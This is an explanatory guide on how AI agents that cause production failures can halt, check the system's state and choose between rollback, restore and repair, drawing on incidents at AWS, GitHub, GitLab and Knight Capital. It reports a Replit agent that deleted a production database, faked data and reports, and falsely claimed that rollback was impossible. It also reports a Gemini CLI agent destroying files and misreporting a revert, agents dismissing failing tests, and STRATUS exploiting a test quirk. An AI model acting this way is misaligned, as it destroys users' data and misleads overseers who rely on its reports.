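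An agent that stops making changes should also hold off on commands that are meant to help. On Linux, a deleted file's contents stay on disk for as long as a program has the file open. If an agent deletes a database's files while the database is running, an engineer may still be able to copy them out. Restarting the database, which looks like an obvious repair, would close the files and destroy them.

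An agent that has stopped issuing commands may still be changing the system through things it started earlier, such as a script that works through thousands of records, a job scheduled for later, or sub-agents, which are separate model sessions that handle parts of the task. A sub-agent may also be acting on the same false assumption as the main agent if the main agent included it in the instructions. The agent should list everything it started, stop each item, and confirm that each has ended, because a stop command can fail.

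Automation can spread the damage from a failure by acting on damaged data, as it did at AWS on Christmas Eve 2012. According to AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012), a developer accidentally ran a maintenance process on production at 12:24 pm and did not realise it. The process deleted some of the records that AWS used to configure its load balancers. The load balancers kept working, but whenever one needed to grow or shrink, or a customer changed its settings, AWS's management software reconfigured it from the incomplete records and degraded it.

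Engineers spent hours trying to work out why some requests to the management software succeeded and others failed. At 5:02 pm, more than four and a half hours after the deletion, they disabled the automatic processes that were spreading the damage. At its peak, the failure affected 6.8% of running load balancers. The rest handled traffic correctly, though customers could not change them.

GitHub, which also hosts software projects, stopped changes much sooner during an outage in October 2018. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), a 43-second break in a network connection at 22:52 UTC led its failover software to send new data to databases on the US West Coast instead of the East Coast. By 23:07, responders had locked the company's deployment tools to prevent further changes. At 23:19, they paused the background jobs that built users' web pages and sent webhooks,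 which are automatic notifications to other companies' systems.

When GitHub resumed the paused queue, more than five million notifications were waiting. The system discarded about 200,000 of them because they had passed an expiry limit that the responders did not know about. The responders paused the queue again and raised the limit. An agent that pauses a queue should therefore find out how long its items can wait before they expire.

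Companies can also put a stop control outside the model, so that it works even if the agent hasn't noticed anything wrong. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes emergency controls at Google that let engineers pause every action agents have in progress and block new ones.

### Operations that are more dangerous half-finished

A failover, which moves a service from one database to another, is an exception to the rule of stopping at once. If an agent halts after the new database starts accepting writes but before the old one stops, both take in new data and neither has a complete record. Even a few seconds of this can cause a long disruption. In GitHub's 2018 outage, the East Coast databases held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 on one of the busiest clusters. The West Coast databases were meanwhile accepting new data,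 so GitHub could not safely switch back. Its service was degraded for just over 24 hours.

A migration, which changes the structure of a database, can be similar. GitHub (2021) described an outage in which some of its read replicas, the copies that answer queries, locked up during a table rename. They crashed, recovered briefly and crashed again under the load of user requests. The engineers took user traffic away from the broken replicas until the replicas could finish the rename, and accepted that the site would be less available in the meantime.

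Whether an agent should interrupt a running operation immediately usually depends on the kind of operation. It should interrupt a deletion or an overwrite immediately, because data the command has not reached is still intact. It can normally interrupt a single database transaction as well, because the database undoes incomplete transactions. If the operation moves, converts or switches something, the agent should first check the tool's documentation or progress output for a safe stopping point, and should halt everything else in the meantime.

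An agent that is unsure whether to kill a program can sometimes suspend it while deciding. But a suspended program may hold locks that block other users, so the suspension should last a minute or two at most.

An agent could also misuse the exception to justify carrying on with its plan. The danger of leaving a step half-finished is a reason to complete the command already running, but not to start the next one.

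### Preserving logs and surviving copies

The agent should save the exact commands it ran, their output, the times and the identifiers of whatever it changed or deleted. It should do this before the harness summarises that part of the session, because a summary such as "removed an old volume" may leave out the identifier that a provider needs to find the data. It should save these notes somewhere other than the damaged disk, because new files there can overwrite the deleted ones.

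Routine jobs can delete or overwrite the surviving copies of the data. GitLab's export system was set up to delete backups after a set time, and a nightly job can replace the last good copy with a copy of the damaged data. Some providers delay deletion, but only for a fixed period, which is now 48 hours at Railway. The agent should note every such deadline and ask someone to suspend the deletion or overwriting. If the agent has the authority to suspend it, this is one of the few changes worth making before the current state is known.

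GitHub kept its databases' binary logs, which record every write, so it could later work out which stranded writes it could merge automatically and which it had to ask users about. Users had already repeated some of the stranded writes.

### What a state check has to establish

A state check has six questions to answer. The times below are typical ones for a small or medium-sized system.

| What to establish | Where to look | Usual time |
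|---|---|---|
| Which machine, account and environment this is | Host name, current account, database address, the provider's list of projects | Seconds |
| What changed, and when | The agent's trace, command history, the provider's activity log | Seconds to minutes |
| Whether the damage is still spreading | Two counts of errors or damaged records, a minute apart | Minutes |
| What users have written since | The newest records in every copy that still accepts data | Seconds to minutes |
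| Which backups exist and whether they restore | A list with dates and sizes, then a trial restore on a separate machine | Seconds for the list, often hours for the restore |
| Who else is acting | The incident channel, deployment logs, open database sessions | Seconds |

The agent should have read-only access while it establishes the current state, and the company should enforce this with credentials that cannot write. Reading can also do harm, for example when a query counts every row of a huge table on a database that is already overloaded.

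Google Music's engineers disabled the deletion program before they measured the damage, so the damage could no longer grow while they measured it. They counted about 600,000 wrongly deleted references to audio files, belonging to 21,000 users. They knew the count was hasty and the real number could be higher.

Data that users save after a failure limits which repairs are safe. According to the University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019), someone meant to restore an old backup to a test server but restored it over the university's live GitLab server. The responders took about an hour to find a later backup because they were confused about the order of events. By then the live database had diverged from that backup, so restoring it meant dealing with whatever users had saved in the meantime. Listing all the backups by date at the start would have avoided that delay.

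A backup can appear in a list and still not work. Google advises teams to check whether their backups are complete or empty, whether they have enough machines to restore them, how long a restore takes, and whether it depends on anything outside their control. Google Music's restore depended on an offsite storage vendor, which failed to send 1,862 of the tapes on the first request. Only 436,223 of the roughly 600,000 lost tracks were on tape.

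An agent should not assume that no backup exists just because it cannot see one. Google describes a practice called lazy deletion, in which a cloud provider immediately hides deleted data from the customer but keeps it for up to a few weeks. An agent using the customer's credentials cannot see that data. PocketOS similarly could not see Railway's disaster backups. In this situation, the agent should report that it can find no backup from the customer's account and that someone should ask the provider.

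Knowing who else is acting matters more when several agents or engineers have access. Two responders who each restore a different backup can undo each other's work, and an agent may mistake a colleague's deliberate shutdown for more damage. Google's system for approving agents' actions checks for other actions in progress before it allows a new one.

### Why a timeout does not show what happened

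When a request times out, it may not have reached the service, or the service may have carried it out and the reply may have been lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicated actions by AI agents, lists five possible states of the effect: absent, complete, late, partial or duplicated. A network acknowledgement doesn't prove that the service carried out the request, because the receiving computer can acknowledge data before the intended program has processed it, as a textbook chapter from Manning explains.

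Checking the system's state after a timeout removes some of the doubt about which requests took effect, but not all of it. Suppose that out of 100 requests that time out, 60 have taken effect, 30 never will, and 10 are still being processed. An agent that resends all of them duplicates 70 actions. If it checks first, it can skip the 60 that have taken effect. The other 40 look the same because none of them has taken effect yet, so if the agent resends them, it duplicates the 10 that are still being processed.

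*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* calls two outcomes observation-equivalent if they produce the same response with the same probability and every read returns the same result until the effect becomes visible. In the example, the odds are 30 to 10 that a missing action never ran rather than being late, and reading again cannot change those odds until the late actions appear. *RetryBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle this situation, notes that an agent needs a separate, authoritative source to rule out a late effect, such as the service's own record of what happened to the request.

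Checking the external state before retrying an action is much better than resending it blindly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a program that does this check before it allows an agent to retry. The program significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting tested, and the agents still completed most of their tasks.

A deletion or restore that times out during an incident may still be running. If the agent reports that nothing was lost after a deletion times out, the data may disappear a minute later. If it starts a second restore after the first times out, the second could collide with the first or overwrite what users have entered since. The agent should record the timed-out operation as "outcome unknown" and keep checking whether it finished. Repeating the operation is safe only if it is idempotent, meaning that running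 it twice has the same effect as running it once.

### Replit, July 2025

The Replit agent's false statement that a rollback was impossible shows what can happen when an agent presents an inference as a fact. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an application. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) reports that he was delighted with it on 17 July but complained the next day that it had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The agent then deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune.

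When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, but the situation it describes is common. An empty result might mean that the data is gone, that the agent is connected to a different database, or that its account lacks permission to see the rows. Each possibility calls for a different response, but none calls for writing to the database.

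The agent said a rollback would not work because the feature did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. By 19 July, Lemkin had found that the rollback worked. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation described rollback as reverting database changes too. The same passage says that a rollback affects the development environment, which left unclear what would happen to a production database. The documentation was still a good reason to look for a checkpoint before declaring the data lost. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

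According to the same documentation, a rollback also discards the conversation with the agent. A user who rolls back without first saving the conversation may recover the data but lose the best record of how it disappeared.

Lemkin also said the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. An agent that checks a recovery by counting rows would accept a table like that, so it would have to look for specific records the user knows are real.

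### Separating observation from memory and inference

An agent's account of the state should mark whether each statement is observed, remembered, or inferred. "At 14:05 the provider's list showed no volume with this identifier" is an observation. Remembered statements come from earlier in the context, a summary, or the model's general training. The GitLab engineer, for example, remembered being on the secondary. The Replit agent's statement that every version was gone seems to have been inferred.

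An agent should give the time of each old observation, because a tool result from before the failure may no longer describe the system. For PocketOS, a fair first account would have been that the provider had accepted a request to delete a volume, that the agent had assumed the volume was for staging and had not checked, and that the state of the backups was unknown. That account would have been short but true, and it would have let Crane ask Railway the right question.

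An agent that marks its sources can still miss the damage if its check depends on the mistake that caused it. For example, a configuration file might label the production database as "staging", and the agent might delete a table from it. If the agent then uses the same file to connect to production, it will query a different database and find nothing wrong. The provider's list of databases or the live website would reveal the problem, because neither depends on the label.

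Wang and colleagues found this weakness in the tests that agents write for themselves. In stages that followed a failure, agents finished 713 times with their own tests passing, but only 24.5% of that work passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. Some of the agents' tests were too narrow. But in 239 stages that did not follow a failure, the agents' tests covered every stated requirement and passed, and the work was still wrong. In 54% of those stages, the work had faulty logic or the agent had misread the specification. An agent that misunderstands a requirement tends to repeat the misunderstanding in its test.

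Failing tests did not help much either. In 367 stages, the agent's last test result was a failure, and in 321 of them the agent declared the failure unrelated to its work or older than it. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from before the stage began, but it did so in only 23 cases. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45% of the stages that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests, but the agent could not know which without that comparison.

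A useful check must be able to give a different result if the agent's belief is false. The agent can check the same fact by a different method or use a source it did not write. Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply this principle to software development at Google, where the agent that writes code must be isolated from the one that writes the tests or reviews the result. During an incident, a second person can provide this independent check. A fresh model instance can also do so to some extent, since it may interpret the same evidence differently.

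### The time that checking takes

Checking delays the repair and prolongs the outage for users, but most of the checks that would have prevented the worst mistakes described here are quick. Printing the server's name takes less than a second and would have prevented the deletion that took GitLab about 18 hours to recover from. Listing Replit's checkpoints or Cambridge's backups would have taken perhaps a minute.

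Many checks can also run at the same time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe read-only agents that gather logs, recent changes and monitoring data in parallel whenever an alert fires, with a limit of about two minutes. A related system gives the engineer on duty a likely cause, ways to verify it and links to the evidence. In a controlled comparison at Google, this second system reduced the average time to mitigation by 10%, which suggests that well-organised reading can save more time than it takes. However, the result comes from the company that built the system, and it measures help for human responders, so it does not show that agents will finish sooner if they pause to check.

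Slower checks can run while someone contains the harm, because containment rarely requires knowing the cause. In 2012, AWS could have paused its automatic reconfiguration as soon as load balancers began to fail after changes, then kept looking for the reason. Google Music's engineers split into two groups, one to recall the backup tapes and the other to find the bug. The second group spent some time on a wrong theory, but this did not delay the tapes.

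A trial restore is the slowest check, but it is also the first part of a possible repair. The agent can start it early on a separate machine, and nothing is lost if responders later choose another course. It makes sense to restore a small piece first, to find out early whether the method works. In 2012, AWS's first method of restoring its lost records ran for several hours and failed to produce a usable copy, so the engineers had to find another.

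A few checks are slow and cannot run alongside containment. Whether the agent should run them before containment depends on how much harm each minute of delay would do and how likely the agent is to be wrong.

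## Choosing between rollback, restore, repair and waiting

After the state check, an agent usually has several options, and the best one depends on what the check found. Responders often combine them.

| Option | What it does | What makes it safe | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Returns software or configuration to an earlier version | The old version still works with today's data and with neighbouring systems | It also removes good changes made since |
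| Restore from backup | Replaces damaged data with an earlier copy | A backup that works, and a copy of the current data taken first | It overwrites what users have saved since |
| Repair forward | Fixes the present state with a new change | A correct diagnosis and time to test | A second mistake made in a hurry |
| Compensating action | Offsets an effect that nobody can undo, for example with a refund | A full list of the people affected, and authority to act for the company | People have already acted on the original |
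| Isolation | Cuts off the damaged or misbehaving part | The rest of the system can run without it | Users of that part lose service |
| Waiting | Changes nothing and watches | The harm is not growing, and someone has set a time to decide again | A deadline passes, such as the expiry of a backup |

People use "rollback" for both software and data, but rolling back software doesn't correct data it has already written. Suppose an agent deploys a pricing program that writes wrong prices to a database for an hour. Rolling back the program stops new wrong prices within minutes, but someone still has to correct the existing records and perhaps refund customers who paid too much.

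Some options are also much easier to reverse than others. An engineer who disconnects the wrong server can reconnect it, but restoring an old backup over a live database destroys the newer data unless somebody copied it first. An agent that has just caused a failure has reason to doubt its own diagnosis, so it should favour options it can reverse.

### Why undoing an action may not bring back the earlier state

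A production system keeps changing after a mistake, so undoing the mistake can also erase later changes that users want to keep. Undo in a text editor avoids this problem because nobody else is changing the document.

Data formats change too. A new version of a program might split a customer's name into two fields, and the old version would then look for a field that no longer exists. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a Google payments outage in March 2022 caused by this kind of mismatch in *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*. Engineers removed every use of a database field from the code, then removed the field itself. But one part of the system received new releases slowly, so its live version still used the field, and customers could not complete payments. A rollback can create the same mismatch because it runs old code on newer data. Teams that expect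 to need rollbacks keep the old field for a while after they stop using it.

Other effects lie outside the system. Vanlightly gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, which the recipient cannot unread. Restoring the database that triggered the email would make things slightly worse, because the company would lose its record of sending it.

An agent can also be wrong about what its action did, in which case reversing the action it thinks it took does not help. Vanlightly recounts a case from July 2025 involving Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A user asked it to move his files into a new subdirectory. The command to create the subdirectory failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded and moved each file to a place that did not exist, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to revert the operation, it looked for the files in the subdirectory because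 it was reversing the move it believed it had made. An undo log therefore has to record results as well as commands. An agent can also report that it has reverted a change when it has not, so its report is a poor substitute for the log.

### An example: 2,000 deleted records

Suppose an agent deletes 2,000 records from a company's database at 10:00, and someone notices at 10:40. Customers add 30 records a minute, so by then they have added 1,200. The company can restore the database to its state just before the deletion, which takes 20 minutes.

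If the agent restores that version over the live database, the 2,000 records are back at 11:00 and the 1,200 new ones are gone. The company must also stop accepting writes during the restore, which turns away another 600. If it keeps accepting writes, those 600 are lost as well.

The agent could instead restore a separate copy of the database while the live one keeps running. At 11:00 it starts comparing the two, then copies the 2,000 missing records back to the live database. If comparing them and checking for conflicts takes 40 minutes, the work ends at 11:40 and no records are lost. This saves 1,200 records, but the 2,000 are missing for 40 minutes longer.

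Merging is harder than copying rows. If the deleted records were car bookings, the booking system would have listed those cars as free from 10:00 onwards. Suppose it rented 50 of them to other customers. The agent can put back 1,950 bookings without trouble, but restoring the other 50 would leave two customers expecting the same car. Someone has to decide who gets it and offer the other customer a replacement or a refund. Some customers may also have noticed their booking was missing and rebooked, so the agent has to check for duplicates when merging.

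Databases with built-in version control make this kind of merge easier. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes one that can snapshot a table, branch it, list the differences between two versions and merge them under explicit rules for conflicts. Those rules can determine which version of a row to keep, but not which of two customers should get the car.

Several facts would change the choice:

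- **Nobody has written anything since 10:00.** This is common in a test environment or at night. The full restore then loses nothing and is simpler.
- **The only backup is from 2:00 that morning.** At the same rate of writing, a full restore would lose 520 minutes of work, or 15,600 records. A merge would lose only whatever had changed in the 2,000 deleted records since 2:00.
- **The agent cannot tell what it damaged.** If its script also altered an unknown number of other records, copying back 2,000 rows leaves the rest wrong. It may be better to reverse the merge: export the 1,200 new records, restore everything to 10:00 and add the new records back.
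- **People need the missing records urgently.** If they are medication orders in a hospital, 40 minutes is a long time. Staff could read from the separate copy from 11:00 while the merge continues.
- **Another program is about to act on the gap.** If a job at 11:00 emails everyone who no longer has a booking, pausing that job comes before either repair.
- **The database only hid the records.** Many applications mark a record as deleted and keep it. The agent can then clear the mark in seconds and needs no backup.

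If none of these applies, the merge is the better default. In every case, the agent should make sure a copy of the current database is saved before anyone restores over it, so that a wrong choice wastes time but doesn't lose data.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

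The router received customers' orders and sent them to the exchanges as one or more smaller orders. Knight had written new code for it to support a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the function that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature.

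In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. When trading opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in 4 million trades.

While the router went on trading, Knight's staff looked for the fault and tried uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, though rolling back the day's new software is a reasonable first guess when something breaks on launch day. Orders were still arriving with the flag, and the old code on those seven servers now responded to it as the eighth server had. The old version had been harmless only because no orders carried the flag. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of the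 rollback or how much of the loss came after it.

A safe rollback would have had to stop the flagged orders as well as remove the code. Comparing the software on the eight servers would have shown which one was different. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody used them to diagnose the failure.

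Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis. It would have delayed customers' orders, and the router handled about one per cent of trading in US-listed shares. But Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router stayed connected. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. An agent needs such guidance in advance, including which systems it may disconnect on its own.

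A rollback could not undo the trades, because other firms had already bought or sold the shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it did not own, and its loss came from those positions.

### GitHub, October 2018

When GitHub's engineers had to choose a repair in the 2018 outage, the East Coast databases held a few seconds of writes that had not reached the West Coast, and the West Coast databases held more than 30 minutes of newer writes. GitHub decided to "fail forward" by keeping the West Coast databases as the current version, rebuilding the East Coast ones from backups, and letting them catch up. Meanwhile, its East Coast applications had to send every write across the country, and most could not cope with the delay. GitHub knew this would make the service unusable for many people, and describes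 its strategy as putting data integrity ahead of usability and speed of recovery.

| Time since the network break | State of the recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min | Restores from backup are under way for all affected databases |
| 7 h 59 min | Several databases are restored; GitHub expects to finish in about two hours |
| 12 h 20 min | All primary databases are back on the East Coast, but many read-only copies are hours behind |
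| 17 h 32 min | The copies have caught up and the original arrangement is back |
| 24 h 11 min | GitHub has processed the backlog of notifications and page builds |

The two-hour estimate was wrong by more than seven hours. GitHub had assumed that the copies would keep catching up at a steady rate, but their progress slowed as users in Europe and then America started work. At one point the delays were growing, and the engineers had to add servers to share the reading. GitHub tested restores from backup every day and knew how long they took, but it had never needed to rebuild a whole group of databases that way. An agent estimating how long a restore will take should allow for the traffic expected later in the day.

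Instead of accepting a day of poor service, GitHub could have set the West Coast writes aside, gone back to the East Coast and merged them in afterwards. But when it published its analysis more than a week later, its staff were still reconciling the few seconds of stranded East Coast writes. Reconciling more than half an hour of West Coast writes would have been a far larger job, with more chances for error. GitHub reports that it ultimately lost no user data. Accepting a day of poor service would be harder to defend where recent data matters little, such as in a game that records high scores.

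### The case for rolling back first

Going back to an earlier state was wrong or unsafe in the Knight and GitHub cases, but many engineers still recommend trying it first. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, argues for this approach, drawing on her work at Google. A generic mitigation is an action that helps with many kinds of outage and doesn't require responders to understand the particular one. Rolling back a release is the most common. Others include moving traffic to another region, adding capacity, blocking a harmful user and quarantining a bad database row. Users suffer until someone mitigates the problem, and diagnosis is very hard to speed up. It is easier to prepare a few such actions in advance and investigate once users are safe.

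Studies of incidents give this some support. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines severe incidents at Microsoft Teams. According to Satarin's summary slides (2023), responders mitigated nearly 80% of the 152 incidents without fixing code or configuration, although bugs in code or configuration had caused about 40%. Rollback was the most common method, at 22.4%, followed by infrastructure changes at 21.1%. Manual fixes to code and configuration took significantly longer than rollbacks. In a study of incidents caused by software bugs, Liu and colleagues similarly found that responders resolved 56% without patching the faulty code, according to the blog post *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019).

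The 80% figure supports mitigating before repairing, but only partly supports rollback, because it includes incidents that somebody outside the team fixed (15.8%) and transient ones (7.9%). The speed comparison is also hard to interpret, because engineers tend to roll back when they have an obvious recent change to suspect, and such incidents would probably be quicker to end by any method. Ghosh and colleagues also excluded about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem.

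For agents, the larger limitation of rollback is that it only fixes some kinds of failure. It suits a bad release or setting. In the Teams incidents, rollback ended 47% of those caused by configuration bugs, while a new configuration fix ended 21%. An agent that has just changed a setting and recorded the previous value is well placed to roll it back. But if an agent has deleted a database, rolling back releases won't recover the data.

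Mace writes that far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe and learn otherwise during an outage. She adds that responders need to understand the type of failure, even if they don't know its cause. If a new release is producing errors in one region, moving the traffic elsewhere will help only until the next region receives the release. She also says that tools nobody practises with don't work when they are needed.

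Rollback also becomes harder to justify as changes accumulate. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed change to a program's code). When AI tools produce code quickly, dozens of changes may follow the faulty one. Returning to the last good version removes them all, including any that closed a security hole. The researchers recommend feature flags, which can switch off one feature and leave the rest of the release running, and AI tools that write a targeted fix. Google used a feature switch to end the crashes in its June 2025 outage. A targeted fix, unlike a rollback, requires a correct diagnosis.

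The risk of undoing a mistake depends a good deal on how long ago it happened. If the agent notices a bad setting after two minutes, it can probably change it back with little risk beyond a surge of load when the service returns. After a day, it needs to find out what else has changed and who now depends on the new value before changing it back.

### Matching the risk to the harm, and waiting

Walcer and colleagues advise that the riskiness of a mitigation should scale with the severity of the outage. They learned this from a 15-minute global outage at YouTube in 2016, when responders tried a risky load-shedding procedure that failed to end the outage and caused a cascading failure. A risky repair can do less further damage when everything is already down, and responders can then make an informed decision to skip the usual procedures. But an agent has no reason to restart a database at night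 to fix one report page that nobody will open before 8:00.

Waiting is often the right choice for small failures. It also suits a system that is already recovering, such as a database copy that is catching up, because a restart could make it start over. Waiting is dangerous when the harm grows with time. In the deleted-records example, every ten minutes of waiting adds 300 new records that a full restore would destroy, and more of the freed cars go to new customers.

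An agent that decides to wait should write down what it is watching, what would make it act and when it will look again. "Queue length was 4,000 at 14:10 and should be under 2,000 by 14:30; if not, ask the database team" is a plan someone else can check. Without a limit like this, waiting can turn into neglect, particularly if the session ends and the next one has no record of the problem.

### Compensation and sagas

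Software for undoing a series of actions is much older than AI agents. A saga is a long transaction divided into steps, each with a compensating step that offsets it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which proposes the method for agents, credits Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) with the idea. If the steps are T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and the fourth fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

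T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

For a car rental, T₁ might reserve the car, T₂ charge the customer's card, T₃ send a confirmation and T₄ register the driver with the insurer. If T₄ fails, the system sends a cancellation notice, refunds the card and releases the car. It works in reverse order because later steps depend on earlier ones. Releasing the car first could let someone else book it while the first customer still held a valid confirmation.

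Running a saga's compensating steps doesn't return the world to its earlier state. If an agent reserves a car and then cancels the reservation, another customer may have looked for a car in the meantime, found nothing and gone to a competitor. The first customer has also received two confusing emails. A compensating step can itself fail, so it needs to be idempotent, or the agent may refund the same customer twice when it retries. Somebody must also have written the compensating step beforehand, so an agent that runs an unplanned terminal command has no such step to undo it.

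### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of AI agents that repair cloud services without human approval. Their safety rule is that an attempted repair must never leave the system in a worse state than before. To apply it, they needed a number for how bad a state is. The severity of a state s is

μ(s) = w₁ · A + w₂ · V + w₃ · L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are positive weights. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe.

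STRATUS records the current state, runs a plan of at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the result. Otherwise a separate undo agent reverses the commands, latest first. Severity between plans can therefore never exceed its original level. The proof of this assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make the second assumption more realistic, STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

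In one of the paper's illustrations, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The other agents never see the two higher values, but users still experience worse service during those minutes.

STRATUS, using the model GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated cloud failures. The best of the other agents solved six. The full version of STRATUS undoes a failed attempt before trying again. When limited to one attempt, it solved two problems. When it could retry but had to start from whatever its last attempt had left behind, it solved three and took about 50% longer than the full version. Nearly all the benefit of retrying therefore came from undoing the failed attempt first.

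Thirteen problems is a small sample, and GPT-4o is now a very old model. Newer models would presumably get more repairs right the first time and need the undo less often. STRATUS also solved nine of a second set of 18 problems, from ITBench. But in eight ITBench problems it took advantage of a quirk of the tests, where restarting a failed component removed the injected fault. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting may not fix real faults such as bad configurations.

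The rule protects only what the severity score measures. If a plan deletes customer records that no alert monitors, the score doesn't change and STRATUS keeps the result, unless its filter for destructive commands catches the deletion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may miss some destructive commands, and that data inside applications and interactions with the outside world may need compensation rather than a simple undo. The lock that keeps out other agents doesn't stop customers from writing to the database while it is held, so STRATUS doesn't solve the problem of the 1,200 new records.

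### Checkpoints for agents

Coding agents can undo changes using checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent's files. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) compares how several agents do this. By default, Cline saves a checkpoint after each file change and terminal command, with no limit on how long it keeps them. If the user enables checkpoints in Hermes, it saves one before changing files or running a command that it recognises as destructive. By default, Hermes leaves out files larger than 10 MB and keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project, so the last good one may already be gone if the agent damages something and then makes many further edits before anyone notices.

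*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a mechanism that keeps a separate git repository outside the agent's working directory and records the directory after each step. To go back, it compares the current files with the saved ones, removes those the agent created, reverses edits and brings back deleted files. It covers only tracked paths within the directory tree, so it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its volume at Railway while its files were untouched.

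Other systems save the agent's execution as well as its files. Shepherd, by Yu, Chong and colleagues (2026), keeps a reversible record of what an agent has done, so that a user or another agent can return to an earlier point and try a different course. Open Source For You (2026) reported Shepherd's release in August 2026 as an early test version that confines agents to a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer. AgentGit (2025) applies version control to systems made up of several agents. Rewinding an agent's record after a failure can usefully remove a mistaken belief from its context. It can also remove the agent's memory of what it did to outside systems, where the effects remain, so the agent could send the same payment again. Anyone who rewinds an agent during an incident should first save the full trace and give the agent a note of every outside action it has already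 taken.

Rolling back can be technically possible and still be wrong, because later work depends on the part being undone. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. One subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes times, and the next picks a time and sends invitations. The assistant then discovers that the first subtask used out-of-date calendars. It can restore the checkpoint from before that subtask and run it again, but it has already sent the invitations, perhaps for a time that isn't on the new list.

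DART checks for this before it restores anything. It identifies which subtask failed, then checks whether any finished subtask has used the failed subtask's output and whether that subtask had effects that the rules forbid undoing. DART restores the most recent checkpoint that passes these checks. If none passes, it blocks the partial rollback and reruns the whole task. In the researchers' tests, it recovered correctly in every case where later work depended on the failed subtask, and an audit across five domains found no case where it had allowed an unsafe rollback.

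Rerunning the whole task produces a consistent schedule but doesn't withdraw the first invitations, so the assistant still has to send a correction. DART also requires people to describe each subtask's inputs, outputs and effects in advance. It acts only on failures that produce a visible signal, such as an error or a timeout. If an agent deletes the wrong records with a valid command, it gets a success message, so DART would not act.

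## Carrying out the repair and checking that it worked

An agent should carry out its chosen repair in small steps. Before each step, it writes down what it expects to happen and by when. It then makes one change of limited scope, checks the system again and compares the result with what it wrote. It continues only if the two match. Otherwise it stops and usually reverses the change, because it has misunderstood something about the system.

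Suppose an agent has mistakenly lowered a service's limit on database connections, and 30% of requests now fail on each of the service's 12 copies. The agent plans to restore the old limit on one copy and writes: "Errors on this copy should be below 1% within two minutes." After two minutes, they are at 27%, far above what the agent predicted, so the step has failed, and the agent has changed only one copy. If it had only expected errors to "go down", it might have taken the drop from 30% for progress and changed the other 11 copies.

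An agent that makes several changes at once can't tell what each one did. Suppose it raises the limit, restarts a cache and rolls back yesterday's release together. If errors fall, it doesn't know which change to keep. If errors rise, one change may have fixed the fault while another created a new one. The agent can keep or reverse each of the three changes, which gives eight combinations, and sorting through them on a live system takes longer than making the changes one by one.

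Some failures need more than one change, so a correct change can appear to have no effect. SREGym, the collection of simulated incidents by Clark and colleagues, includes metastable failures that combine a bad application setting with a cap on computing resources. Correcting the setting doesn't end the overload by itself, so the intended repair also removes the cap and restarts the application. An agent can allow for this by writing down what it expects from the part it is changing and, separately, from the whole service. If the new setting is in effect but users still get errors, the agent can keep the change and look for a second fault.

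Writing expectations also takes time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called ORBIT that must state the expected effect of every tool call and a check to confirm it. In the paper's tests, ORBIT grouped alerts well but never changed anything, because it spent its few steps on reading, reporting and handing work to sub-agents. Requiring a written expectation only for changes probably makes more sense.

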